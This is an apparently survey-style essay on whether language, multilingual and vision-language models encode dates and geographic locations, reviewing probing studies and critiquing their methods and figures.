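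The news data is a stronger test because it has far more dates. Feuerstein and colleagues took articles from the World section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025 and averaged the vectors of each day's titles and subtitles. They chose the seeds in three ways: from the first and last days, from random days with "early" and "late" assigned at random, and from random days sorted by date. The second is a control, whose τ should be close to zero. Seeds from the first and last days gave a high τ with all the models they tested. Sorted random seeds did clearly better than the control and, when there were many, better than seeds from the first and last days. They plot these values but don't list them.

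Ordering worked better over long periods than over short ones, and better when the seeds were close to the dates being ordered. It failed outside the range of the seeds, where days before the first seed or after the last did not continue along the axis.

### Is it time or a change of topic?

The axis probably fails outside the seed dates because of how the score is calculated. Suppose the early seeds are about the pandemic and the late ones are about the war in Ukraine. A 2025 article about tariffs doesn't resemble either group much, so both sums are small and the article ends up near the middle of the ranking instead of at the end.

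Feuerstein and colleagues accept this reading, saying that the axis reflects a drift in topics rather than a universal sense of time. The random control can't rule this out, because it shows that an arbitrary axis would not put the days in order, but an axis that follows the news would pass the same test. When Feuerstein and colleagues masked years, events and people's names in preliminary experiments, some of the order remained. The masking removes the most obvious clues but leaves words such as "lockdown", which can date an article almost as well.

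The same doubt applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines. A model can recall when Cleopatra died, but it usually has to infer a headline's date from the content, and a probe can learn which topics belong to which years. Comparing headlines about events that recur every year, such as the Hajj or the opening of the United Nations General Assembly, would make topics less useful to the probe, although other details could still reveal the year. Barenholtz used another test, leaving whole periods out of the probe's training data, and found that it made predictions of year of death much worse.

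### Places on the same kind of axis

Feuerstein and colleagues also ranked famous places by latitude and longitude, using Google's text-embedding-004 embeddings of only the places' names. With two seed pairs for each axis, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, so about 81% and 90% of pairs of places were in the right order. The ordinary correlations were 0.796 and 0.941. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so its square isn't comparable to the R² of a probe that has to predict degrees. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

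They then tested whether the model represents longitude as a circle. They took well-known cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world places dataset, added the country to each name, and divided the cities into three stretches of longitude, apparently with separate seeds for each. τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle because the last stretch crosses the 180th meridian and its cities still come out mostly in order.

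This doesn't follow, because a separate axis for each stretch can order the cities in that stretch whatever the overall shape. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the vectors for Manhattan, Budapest and Tokyo, the three axes run roughly along $b - a$, $c - b$ and $a - c$. These add up to zero for any three vectors, even random ones, so they always form a closed loop. The cities between two ends only need to resemble the nearer end more than the farther one to come out in order. The country names already help with that, since an American city is likely to resemble "Manhattan, United States" more than a Japanese one does.

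A better test would use the same two axes for all the cities. With $\theta$ as the longitude, a regression could predict $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which change smoothly across the 180th meridian. If the model stores longitude as a loop, a regression fitted without any places around the Pacific should still put those places between Asia and America.

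## Do the results hold for multilingual models and for names in other languages?

Nearly all the place names so far appear as English Wikipedia writes them, even for places in Japan or Brazil. This leaves open whether a model trained on many languages locates places well from their English names, and whether a model that locates "Moscow" well can do the same with "Москва", the city's Russian name.

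Some studies that seem to cover other languages don't. Chen and colleagues say their city names are in the original language, but the examples they print include "Tokyo" and "Shanghai" in Latin letters. The visible difference from the plain version of their list is the accent in "São Paulo". Feuerstein and colleagues used several multilingual embedding models for news dates but tested places with a different model and English names.

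### English names in multilingual models

Godey and colleagues tested two multilingual model families on English names. XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100 languages, scores below comparable English encoders. Godey and colleagues find this interesting because text in many languages should cover more of the world. mGPT, a left-to-right family trained on about 60 languages, scores slightly below Pythia at the same size.

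Multilingual models may do worse because their languages share the same parameters. XLM-R's developers found that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them. XLM-R also has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, five times as many as RoBERTa, and its base version stores 768 numbers for each. These take up 192 million of its roughly 280 million parameters. Its layers are therefore no larger than those of RoBERTa-Base, which has 125 million parameters in total. Godey and colleagues appear to compare models by total parameters, so they match XLM-R-Base with English encoders whose layers are much larger. In mGPT, which has more than a billion parameters, the vocabulary takes up a far smaller share, which is consistent with its smaller deficit.

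XLM-R's vocabulary of 250,000 tokens also makes tokenization a less likely cause, because it has room for many English words. A multilingual tokenizer could still split English names into more pieces, and counting the tokens per name in each model would settle whether it does.

XLM-R's training corpus contains more English than RoBERTa's, about 300 gigabytes against 160. But its developers oversampled languages with less text, so English made up only a small part of what the model processed. XLM-R learned from web pages, while the training text for BERT, RoBERTa and mGPT includes Wikipedia, the source of the test names. The lack of encyclopedia articles could therefore explain some of XLM-R's deficit, even if training on other languages did no harm.

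The test may also miss what a multilingual model gains. Suppose mGPT learned from Vietnamese text where many small Vietnamese towns are. Few of those towns would attract enough readers on English Wikipedia to enter the dataset, and mGPT might connect their locations only with the Vietnamese spellings of their names. If so, mGPT should compare better with Pythia in Vietnam than in Britain. Godey and colleagues break down errors by region only for Pythia, so their results can't confirm this.

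A practical task shows a similar gap. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) uses text embeddings to link locations that people type into their profiles to actual places. A small, mainly English embedding model did better than a multilingual one. For example, the method linked "Kucukyali izmir", which refers to a district in Turkey, to Izmir with the English model and to Pukapuka in the Cook Islands with the multilingual one. The paper gives only anecdotal evidence that the multilingual model does worse on Latin script, and the two models also differ in how they were trained.

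None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding languages. For that, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same English text, once with text in other languages added.

### Testing one place under several names

Researchers would need one list of places with names in several languages to find out whether a model encodes a place similarly under its different names. They would fit one probe to the English names and another to, say, the Hindi names, then test both on the Hindi names of places that neither probe was trained on under any name. They would then compare $R^2_{\text{en}\to\text{hi}}$ with $R^2_{\text{hi}\to\text{hi}}$.

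Leaving the test places out of the training data in every language matters because many names barely change between languages. Paris is also "Paris" in French, so a probe that had memorised the English name would get the French one right too. Even for places the probe wasn't trained on, endings such as "-burg" can indicate the region in both English and German. A regression on the letters alone, trained on English names and tested on names in the other languages, would show how much spelling contributes to the probe's accuracy.

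Names in different scripts share no letters but can still sound alike, as "Berlin" and "Берлин" do. *Symphonym* (2026) presents a system that maps place names from 36 writing systems by sound into one space, which could help sort names by how alike they sound. The most informative names would share neither spelling nor sound across languages. Vienna is "Bécs" in Hungarian, for example, and the usual Chinese name for San Francisco means "old gold mountain".

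Comparisons between languages also need to control for the number of tokens per name. If the tokenizer splits Hindi names into many more tokens than English names, the model may need more layers to combine them, and a layer chosen for English could be too early. Researchers could choose the layer separately for each language and compare names with similar token counts.

No published study seems to have applied a coordinate probe trained on English names to names in other languages, or to have done the same with a date probe. Place names for such a test are available. Wikidata lists names in many languages for well-known places, and *Tatarstan Toponyms* (2026) provides a Russian and Tatar dataset of place names for question answering about their geography.

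### What the possible results would mean

| Hindi-trained probe | English-trained probe on Hindi names | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | about as accurate | the model encodes location in the same directions for both languages |
| accurate | accurate only after subtracting each language's average hidden state | same directions, plus an offset for the language |
| accurate | accurate only after rotating the hidden states | similar arrangement of places, but in different directions |
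| accurate | inaccurate in every case | the model encodes location differently in the two languages |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | the probes can't read location from the Hindi names, so there is little to transfer |

An offset alone can ruin the score. Suppose the hidden state for each Hindi name equals the one for the English name plus a constant vector $c$. An English probe with weights $w$ then shifts every prediction by $w \cdot c$. If its errors otherwise average zero,

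$$R^2_{\text{en}\to\text{hi}} = R^2_{\text{en}\to\text{en}} - \frac{(w \cdot c)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

If every predicted latitude shifted by one standard deviation of the true latitudes, an R² of 0.88 would fall to −0.12, even though the predicted places would keep their positions relative to one another. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the probe as learning a mapping from the model's coordinates to human ones. If a probe fails to transfer between languages, that may mean only that this mapping differs between them.

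*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) inserts hidden states from an English model into separate French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models to test whether they change how those models complete a fact. The transfer worked only after a rotation, and without one it sometimes had the opposite effect. Nothing makes separately trained models use the same directions, so a single multilingual model may well need less correction. A rotation is a stricter test than an arbitrary linear map because it preserves the distances between the names' activations. Researchers could fit an arbitrary map to put the location wherever the English probe reads it, which would show little more than the Hindi-trained probe already does.

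Work on grammar shows why the Hindi-trained probe is necessary. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes on the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B to detect errors in subject-verb agreement and transferred them among 17 languages. Transfer accuracy fell as the linguistic distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, even a probe trained on the same language did no better than guessing. Without those four languages, the correlation was −0.47, and the share of variance explained by distance fell from about 44% to 22%.

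*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that grammar probes transfer across languages in some models, most reliably in Llama models trained on multilingual text.

### Personal names in two scripts

The closest existing experiment uses names of people instead of places. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each with two names for one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Each pair appears in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked models whether the two names belong to the same person. When they asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected nearly all pairs of different people in both scripts.

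They then trained a linear classifier only on hidden states from the Latin pairs and tested it on Devanagari pairs for 120 other people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, was 0.933. The model's own answers reached 0.525, barely better than guessing. Adding one constant to the model's score for "yes" raised this to 0.879, so most of the apparent failure came from a constant offset in that score.

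Spelling could at first explain the classifier's success, because a simple classifier that used only five measures of how alike the two names look also scored 0.933. Gopal and colleagues therefore replaced the non-matching pairs with more similar-looking ones. The spelling classifier then fell to 0.796, while a probe at the question mark scored 0.908. The researchers found close matches for only 25 of the 120 test items, so spelling probably still affects the results somewhat.

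They also tested whether splitting names into fewer tokens helps. Qwen's tokenizer splits Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. Automatic conversion to Latin letters reduced the average from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, depending on the scheme, but did not reliably improve the answers. The usual Latin spellings did improve them, but the automatic schemes produced those spellings for fewer than 5% of names. Familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more than having few tokens, so an experiment with places should use names as people actually write them.

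This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from one script to another. It's weaker evidence of shared knowledge about the people, because the classifier detects whether two names match, which may not require any other information about the person. Wikidata also records birth years, so researchers could use many of the same names to test whether a date probe transfers.

### Facts about places in several languages

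Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied how models recall capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. They disrupted a model's hidden states until it could no longer complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", then restored the states one at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. In Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, the layers where this worked were similar in all four languages.

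They also asked whether a hidden state splits into a fact and a language:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

To test this, researchers blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages. Accuracy generally stayed between that of the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. If the equation held exactly for place names, language would add only a constant, so a probe trained on English would work in another language after subtracting each language's average. But the four languages are closely related and share a script, and country names such as "Canada" and "Kanada" are nearly the same. A model could also encode a fact in similar layers for two languages but along different directions.

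The bias towards English appeared in ordinary text too. Schut and colleagues decoded hidden states from intermediate layers into their most likely words. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in these layers for 41% of words in Aya and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. This result concerns words that a model is about to write, so it may not apply to a place name that the model is reading.

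If names move towards a shared, English-like format, an English probe should transfer best in the middle layers, and better to some languages than to others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) examines sentences in five languages in Llama-3-8B. The languages' hidden states start out separate and converge towards the middle layers, but those for Japanese and Korean stay partly separate from the rest. Dutch and Italian are close to English even in the first and last layers.

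Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measured how well 12 models connect names across languages by asking for translations. The test covered 2,619 facts in 17 languages. In every model, the language pairs with more accurate translations of the facts' subjects also had more consistent recall of the facts, with correlations above 0.7. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt improved recall, which suggests that models often have the fact but fail to retrieve it from the non-English name.

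The consistency score is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model knows 80 facts in English but only 20 of them in Korean, the score is 0.25, even though it knows in English everything it knows in Korean. A low score can therefore result from weak recall in one language as well as from separate representations. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) finds that a shared script does not guarantee consistency either.

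Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, found that models may assign a disputed territory, such as the Spratly Islands, to different countries depending on the language of the question. The islands' coordinates don't depend on who claims them, but if a coordinate probe relied mainly on the country the model assigns, its prediction should move towards China when the name is in Chinese and towards Vietnam when it is in Vietnamese.

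### Separate measurements in each language

Two studies compare how well geography or position can be recovered in different languages, but neither trains a probe on one language and tests it on another. Faisal and Anastasopoulos translated their American news sentences and repeated their search for the neurons that respond to each country. These neurons linked neighbouring countries best with English and French text. In mGPT and BLOOM, the scores for Russian, Greek and Korean were less than half as high.

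This is hardly surprising for BLOOM, because its training languages did not include Russian, Greek or Korean. The result for mGPT is more informative, because it was trained on all three. Still, the method's scores depend heavily on the choice of text. Chinese news from China scored much lower than American news translated into Chinese.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, fitted separate linear probes for English, Chinese and Arabic. Their two tasks use abstract positions instead of real places. In one, the model infers where one object lies relative to another from a chain of statements, and in the other it follows a series of moves to a final position. The table gives the best R² across layers.

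| Model | Task | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | relative position | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| | final position | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | relative position | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| | final position | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

English clearly leads only for relative position. The best layers are similar across languages, at layer 19 or 20 in Qwen and between layers 22 and 26 in Llama. An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to the answers, and these features overlapped little between languages. They conclude that similar behaviour can come from different internal pathways.

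Some of the published values look wrong. For the final position in Llama, the Chinese and Arabic entries have the same R², layer and both error measures. The best layer listed for base Qwen2.5-7B is 31, but the model has only 28 layers. Even if the other values are right, all the information about position comes from the prompt, so these probes can't show what a model has learned about Moscow under either of its names.

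## Do models that see images encode where and when a picture was taken?

An image model receives no place name. If a probe can recover a photograph's coordinates from the model's hidden states, the clues must come from details in the picture, such as road markings, vegetation, house styles or a famous tower.

Locatelli and colleagues compared vision-only models, which learn from images alone, with vision-language models, which also learn from text. Both kinds cut an image into small square patches and process each patch as a token. Image encoders usually have an extra token that summarizes the whole image, and the researchers took the hidden state at that token. For models that pass the image to a language model, they took the hidden state at the last token.

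Among the vision-only models, ViT learns to sort images into labelled categories, ViT-MAE learns to fill in missing patches, and DINOv2 learns to give similar vectors to different views of one image. Web-SSL applies the DINO and MAE methods to a large collection of web images. Among the vision-language models, CLIP and MetaCLIP learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 connect an image encoder to a language model that can answer questions about the image.

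Locatelli and colleagues grouped 4.2 million Flickr photographs by content into 40 clusters, such as streets, food and children, and added a set of landmark photographs from Google. They drew 5,000 images from each of these 41 sources, taking at most five from any cell of a map divided along administrative borders. They fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude at every layer, separately for each source. The table gives R² for some of the models, with the average over all 41 sources.

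| Model | Learned from text | Average | Objects | Landmarks | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE-large | no | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ViT-large | no | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DINOv2-base | no | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2-giant | no | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | no | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| CLIP-base | yes | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CLIP-large | yes | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
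| MetaCLIP-huge | yes | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | yes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B, pretrained | yes | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The location of a photograph can be decoded from model activations, and more accurately when the model learned from text. The larger vision-language models mostly average above 0.4, while every vision-only model except Web-SSL DINO-7B stays below 0.3. No model does well on pictures of objects, presumably because a close-up of a cup could have been taken almost anywhere.

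Five of the vision-language models have median errors of 960 to 1,170 km on landmarks, close to the 1,190 km that Barenholtz found for Pythia-2.8B with place names, at a similar R². The errors are again uneven, with medians of 750 to 960 km in Europe and 4,000 to 8,200 km in South America. Europe supplies about two thirds of the landmark photographs, so some of this gap probably arises because the probe's predictions lean towards the average location.

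The Flickr scores may be slightly too high. Up to five photographs can come from one cell, perhaps taken by one person on one afternoon, and Locatelli and colleagues don't mention keeping such photographs together when they split the data. The landmark scores are less likely to be inflated in this way, because each landmark appears only once.

### What captions add

Locatelli and colleagues point out that DINOv2-giant, with over a billion parameters, has a lower average than the much smaller CLIP-base. The averages are close, at 0.26 and 0.28, but the models lead on different kinds of sources. CLIP-base leads on 22 of the 41 sources, including food, sports, children and printed text, while DINOv2-giant leads on 16, including streets, buildings and landmarks. Training on captions seems to help most where the clues are cultural, though a vision-only model can pick up regional architecture from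 the images alone.

The two models were also trained on different images, so Locatelli and colleagues added a stricter comparison of models all trained on images from the MetaCLIP collection. Only the MetaCLIP models were trained with the collection's captions.

| Model | Parameters | R² on landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-base | 87 million | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP-large | 300 million | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | 600 million | 0.73 |
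| Web-SSL DINO | 300 million | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Web-SSL MAE | 300 million | 0.11 |
| Web-SSL MAE | 1 billion | 0.14 |

At 300 million parameters, the captions appear to raise R² from 0.26 to 0.70. However, longer training may explain part of the gap, because the MetaCLIP models trained for 12.8 billion steps (presumably a count of images) and the smaller DINO models for only 2 billion. The comparison between MetaCLIP-huge and the 7-billion-parameter DINO model is more convincing. The DINO model trained for 8 billion steps and used about seven times as much computation as MetaCLIP-huge, estimated roughly as parameters times steps, but scored 0.17 lower.

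The most likely reason is that captions often name the place. A model that matches photographs of Lisbon with captions containing "Lisbon" is learning from something close to location labels. Training the same model on captions without place names would show whether other text helps too, but Locatelli and colleagues worked with existing models.

They checked whether the models had memorised the captions of the test photographs. Of the 200,000 Flickr images, 17 had coordinates in the caption and 17,634 had a country name. Removing these images and refitting the probes lowered R² by at most 0.025, and for streets R² rose slightly, so exact recall of such captions is not the main explanation for the probes' accuracy. But the filter did not remove images with only a city name in the caption, and it changed only the photographs given to the probe. A model that learned to recognise Lisbon from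 thousands of other captioned photographs would still pass the check.

Vision-only models might also encode location in a form that is hard to recover with a linear probe. Locatelli and colleagues tried a small neural network as the probe and found no significant gain for any model. They also combined the hidden states of all the patches instead of using the summary token, and the vision-only models did worse.

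The gap between CLIP-large and DINOv2-giant was smaller when several of the models were fine-tuned to name a landmark's country from 51 options. CLIP-large was right for 36% of the test images, DINOv2-giant for 32%, DINOv2-large for 29%, ViT-large for 23% and ViT-MAE-large for 15%. The models rank in the same order by R², but the test set has only about 400 images, so CLIP-large's lead over DINOv2-giant amounts to about 16 images. DINOv2-giant, a vision-only model, evidently has most of the visual skills the task requires, even though a linear probe recovers coordinates from it much less accurately than from CLIP-large.

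### Does size matter less once a model has text?

Locatelli and colleagues conclude that R² rises with size in vision-only models but has no clear relationship with size in vision-language models. This is right across families. CLIP-large, whose image encoder has roughly 300 million parameters, has a higher average R² than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

In each family, the larger model has the higher average R². The average rises from 0.28 to 0.48 in CLIP, from 0.34 to 0.40 in Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.42 to 0.44 in pretrained Gemma 3, and from 0.38 to 0.42 in instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Size therefore seems to help in vision-language models too, although the choice of family matters more.

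The comparison across families also puts wide models at a disadvantage. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on 4,000 photographs, which is about five per dimension for CLIP-large (768 dimensions) but barely more than one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (3,584). Reducing all the hidden states to the same number of principal components, as Barenholtz did with the text models, would make the comparison fairer.

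LLaVA-1.5 has the highest average, but its language model may contribute little to that result. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and its average is only 0.03 above that of CLIP-large. In one experiment, Locatelli and colleagues list the width of LLaVA's hidden states as 1,024, which matches the image encoder and not the language model. LLaVA's best layer therefore probably comes before the language model.

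### Location fades in the language layers unless the prompt asks for it

In the vision-only models, R² rises steadily with depth and is usually highest at the last layer, whereas in Llama-2 it levels off around the middle layers.

In the vision-language models that can write text, R² rises over the earlier layers, then stagnates or falls. The layers just after the image enters the language model are a consistently good choice. The decline is mild in LLaVA but severe in Gemma, where R² sometimes drops below zero. Locatelli and colleagues suggest that geographic information gets low priority when the model isn't given a question, because it isn't needed for the text that follows. This is plausible, since later layers are increasingly devoted to predicting the next word.

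They also take the negative scores as a sign that no linear mapping to coordinates exists at those layers. But a ridge probe that finds nothing useful should score about zero. A clearly negative score suggests that the probe overfitted, perhaps because the activations in Gemma's later layers are so large that the penalty had little effect.

Next they instructed the models to guess the image's latitude and longitude. The decline in Gemma became much smaller, and in LLaVA R² now rose through the language layers. Qwen improved most, reaching 0.88 on landmarks, compared with 0.75 or less without a prompt. On landmarks they also tried asking for the city and country, asking "Where is this photo?", and adding 20 random tokens. More explicit questions generally gave higher scores in the later layers, while random tokens brought no significant gain.

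With Llama-2, asking for the location made little or no difference. But the two experiments measure different things. The Llama-2 probe used the hidden state at the name, while the image probe used the one at the end of the input, where the model is about to write its answer. A prompt that follows the image, as it does in the usual format, can affect only what the model collects at the end of the input.

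The 0.88 may therefore come from an answer the model has already worked out, including the first digits of the latitude it is about to write. Comparing the probe's errors with those in the coordinates the model writes would help test this. If both place the same church in the wrong country, the probe is probably reading the answer. Either way, the model must have obtained the location from the picture, so the higher score is good evidence of what Qwen can infer, but weaker evidence that the image's representation itself encodes the location.

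### Can the location in an image be edited?

Locatelli and colleagues also tested which columns of the hidden state the probes need by ranking the columns by the size of their probe weights and refitting the probes with only the top ones. The top 40% or so gave nearly the full R² in all five models tested, and the top 10% gave 90% of it in Qwen. They conclude that a compact subset of columns holds the geographic information. But hidden states contain a lot of repetition, so a random 40% might do almost as well, and they don't report that comparison.

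They did include a random control when they edited the columns. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a source image and a target image, and replaced a share of the source's columns at the last token of layer 1 with the target's:

$$\tilde{a} = a_{\text{source}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{g^c} + a_{\text{target}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{g}$$

Here $g$ is the set of columns with the largest probe weights, $g^c$ is the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies column by column, so each column comes from one image or the other. In a successful example, they replaced half the columns for the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt with those for the Trevi Fountain, and the model then described "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy".

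Such successes are rare. The full test had 208 pairs of famous places in different countries, and an edit counted as successful if the text gave the target's location but kept the source's name.

| Columns replaced | Location changed (top / random) | Name kept (top / random) | Both (top / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
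| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |

The best result is 11% (about 23 pairs) for the top columns and 7% (about 15 pairs) for random columns, a difference that could be due to chance. Locatelli and colleagues note that their scoring requires exact matches, so an otherwise correct output with a small typo counts as a failure, and that longer outputs became unstable.

At 60%, editing the top columns changes the stated location far more often than editing random ones, so the probe has found columns that matter. But the landmark's name usually disappears too, so the edit seems to replace the landmark's identity, including its location. We would expect this from a model that recognises the Trevi Fountain and then recalls that it is in Rome. Editing ordinary street scenes, which have no famous name, would better test whether the model holds location separately from identity.

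The probe weights give some evidence that models encode location in a common format across types of image. Locatelli and colleagues correlated the weights of probes fitted to different image sources, such as streets and food. The average correlation for longitude is 0.61 in LLaVA and 0.59 in CLIP-large, but only 0.30 in DINOv2-giant. Weights fitted to a weak signal are noisy, which lowers the correlation for vision-only models. Noise doesn't explain the whole difference, because Web-SSL DINO-7B has a higher average R² than CLIP-base, but its weights correlate less (0.23 against 0.50).

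### Dating the object in the picture

In the largest study of time in image models, *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) asked vision-language models when the object in a picture first appeared, not when the picture was taken. A photograph of a 1965 car should therefore be dated 1965, even if it was taken last week.

The TIME10k dataset has 10,091 images from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, with dates from 1715 to 2024. Cars (4,393 images) and mobile phones (4,337) make up 87% of it. The rest are ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons.

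Tekaya and colleagues tested 37 models of the CLIP type, which produce vectors for both images and texts. They wrote one sentence for every year from 1700 to 2024, such as "Was built in the year 1965", and computed its vector $T_y$. The predicted year for an image with vector $I$ is the one whose sentence matches it best:

$$y_{\text{pred}} = \arg\max_{y} \; I^\top T_y$$

This method, called "time probing", tests whether the model's own matching of images with texts already puts the images in the right year. Despite the name, it uses no regression or training examples.

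The best model, a large version of EVA-CLIP, was off by 6.2 years on average. The worst was off by 144.5 years, about what one would expect from always answering 1860 for a dataset of mostly recent objects. Training data accounts for much of the variation, as models with almost the same architecture show:

| Image encoder | Training data | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 9.5 |
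| | CommonPool | 144.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 7.8 |
| | MetaCLIP | 18.7 |
| | DFN2B | 34.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 8.2 |
| | MetaCLIP | 6.3 |

The collection alone does not determine how well dates can be read, since MetaCLIP gives a poor result with the smaller encoder and an excellent one with the largest. Larger encoders usually do better, but only up to a point. In OpenAI's CLIP, the error falls from 9.5 years with ViT-B/32 to 7.0 with ViT-L/14. In EVA-CLIP, it falls from 7.7 years with the base encoder to 6.3 with the large one, then stays at about 6.5 for the versions with 8 and 18 billion parameters.

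The averages depend heavily on what the pictures show. The best model's mean error is 2.6 years for cars and 2.7 for phones, but 14 for aircraft, 18 for ships and 33 for instruments and weapons. The phones span only 40 years, so guessing the same year for all of them would do fairly well. The result for cars is more impressive because their dates go back to 1888, although most of the images are probably recent. These errors average 5.4 years when weighted by the number of images, but the overall error given for the same model is 6.2, so the two sets of figures can't come from exactly the same predictions.

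A model could also date a car by recognising exactly which car it is and recalling when it came out. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests vision-language models for this kind of recall by comparing how well they date famous and obscure buildings. TIME10k does not separate famous objects from obscure ones, and its pictures come from Wikimedia, which is probably in many of the training sets.

### Why the wording matters so much

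Tekaya and colleagues tried nine ways of writing the sentence for each year. The errors below are mean absolute errors in years. The last column for each model gives the paper's own accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1 and allows larger errors for older objects.

| Text for each year | CLIP, error | CLIP, score | EVA-CLIP, error | EVA-CLIP, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the year alone | 48.28 | 0.70 | 48.14 | 0.73 |
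| "Year …" | 19.89 | 0.82 | 16.34 | 0.84 |
| "Was first introduced in the year …" | 15.84 | 0.82 | 7.70 | 0.89 |
| "First appeared in the year …" | 15.19 | 0.82 | 14.24 | 0.85 |
| "Was built in the year …" | 8.79 | 0.86 | 7.44 | 0.89 |

With CLIP, the mean error drops from 48 years to under 9 when "Was built in the year" comes before the number, while the accuracy score rises only from 0.70 to 0.86. For recent objects, this score is zero once the error reaches about 15 years, so an answer that is 20 years off scores the same as one that is 250 years off. The bare year must therefore produce a minority of very large errors. For example, if four images in five were dated exactly and the fifth was 240 years off, the mean error would be 48 years. These errors may occur because a number such as 1800 can also be a price or a product name, which the added words rule out.

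"Was built" may do best because most of the images show things that people build, although "First appeared" would be closer to what the dataset measures. Tekaya and colleagues chose "Was built" for the main comparison after testing the phrases on the same images, which favours the results a little. Neither 8.79 nor 7.44 appears among the CLIP and EVA-CLIP results in the main comparison, which uses the same phrase, so the exact figures also depend on details of the set-up.

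This sensitivity differs from the prompt effect in Qwen. The wording here never enters the image encoder, so the image's vector is the same in every row of the table, and only the sentences it is compared with change. A large error with one phrase therefore doesn't show that the image vector lacks the date. A regression fitted to the image vectors would avoid the problem.

### Drawing a timeline through the years

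Matching an image with 325 separate sentences ignores the order of the years. Tekaya and colleagues therefore built a single curve through the sentence vectors. They first reduced the vectors to 13 dimensions with kernel PCA, a variant of principal component analysis. They then took 200 of the reduced vectors in order of date as control points $P_0, \dots, P_{199}$ and drew a Bézier curve:

$$C(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{199} \binom{199}{k} (1-t)^{199-k}\, t^k P_k, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

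They assign each year to the nearest point on this curve. To date an image, they reduce its vector in the same way, find the nearest point on the curve and choose the year closest to that point. In one version they interpolate between the two closest years, so an image one unit from 1960 and three units from 1961 is dated 1960.25.

Each point on a Bézier curve is a weighted average of all its control points, with weights that follow a binomial distribution. At the middle of the curve, the standard deviation of these weights is $\sqrt{199 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 7 control points. The control points are about 1.6 years apart, so the curve averages the sentence vectors over roughly 11 years on either side. Near the year 2000 it averages over about 6 years. This smoothing removes accidental differences between neighbouring years, which may be why the method works at all with noisy sentence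 vectors.

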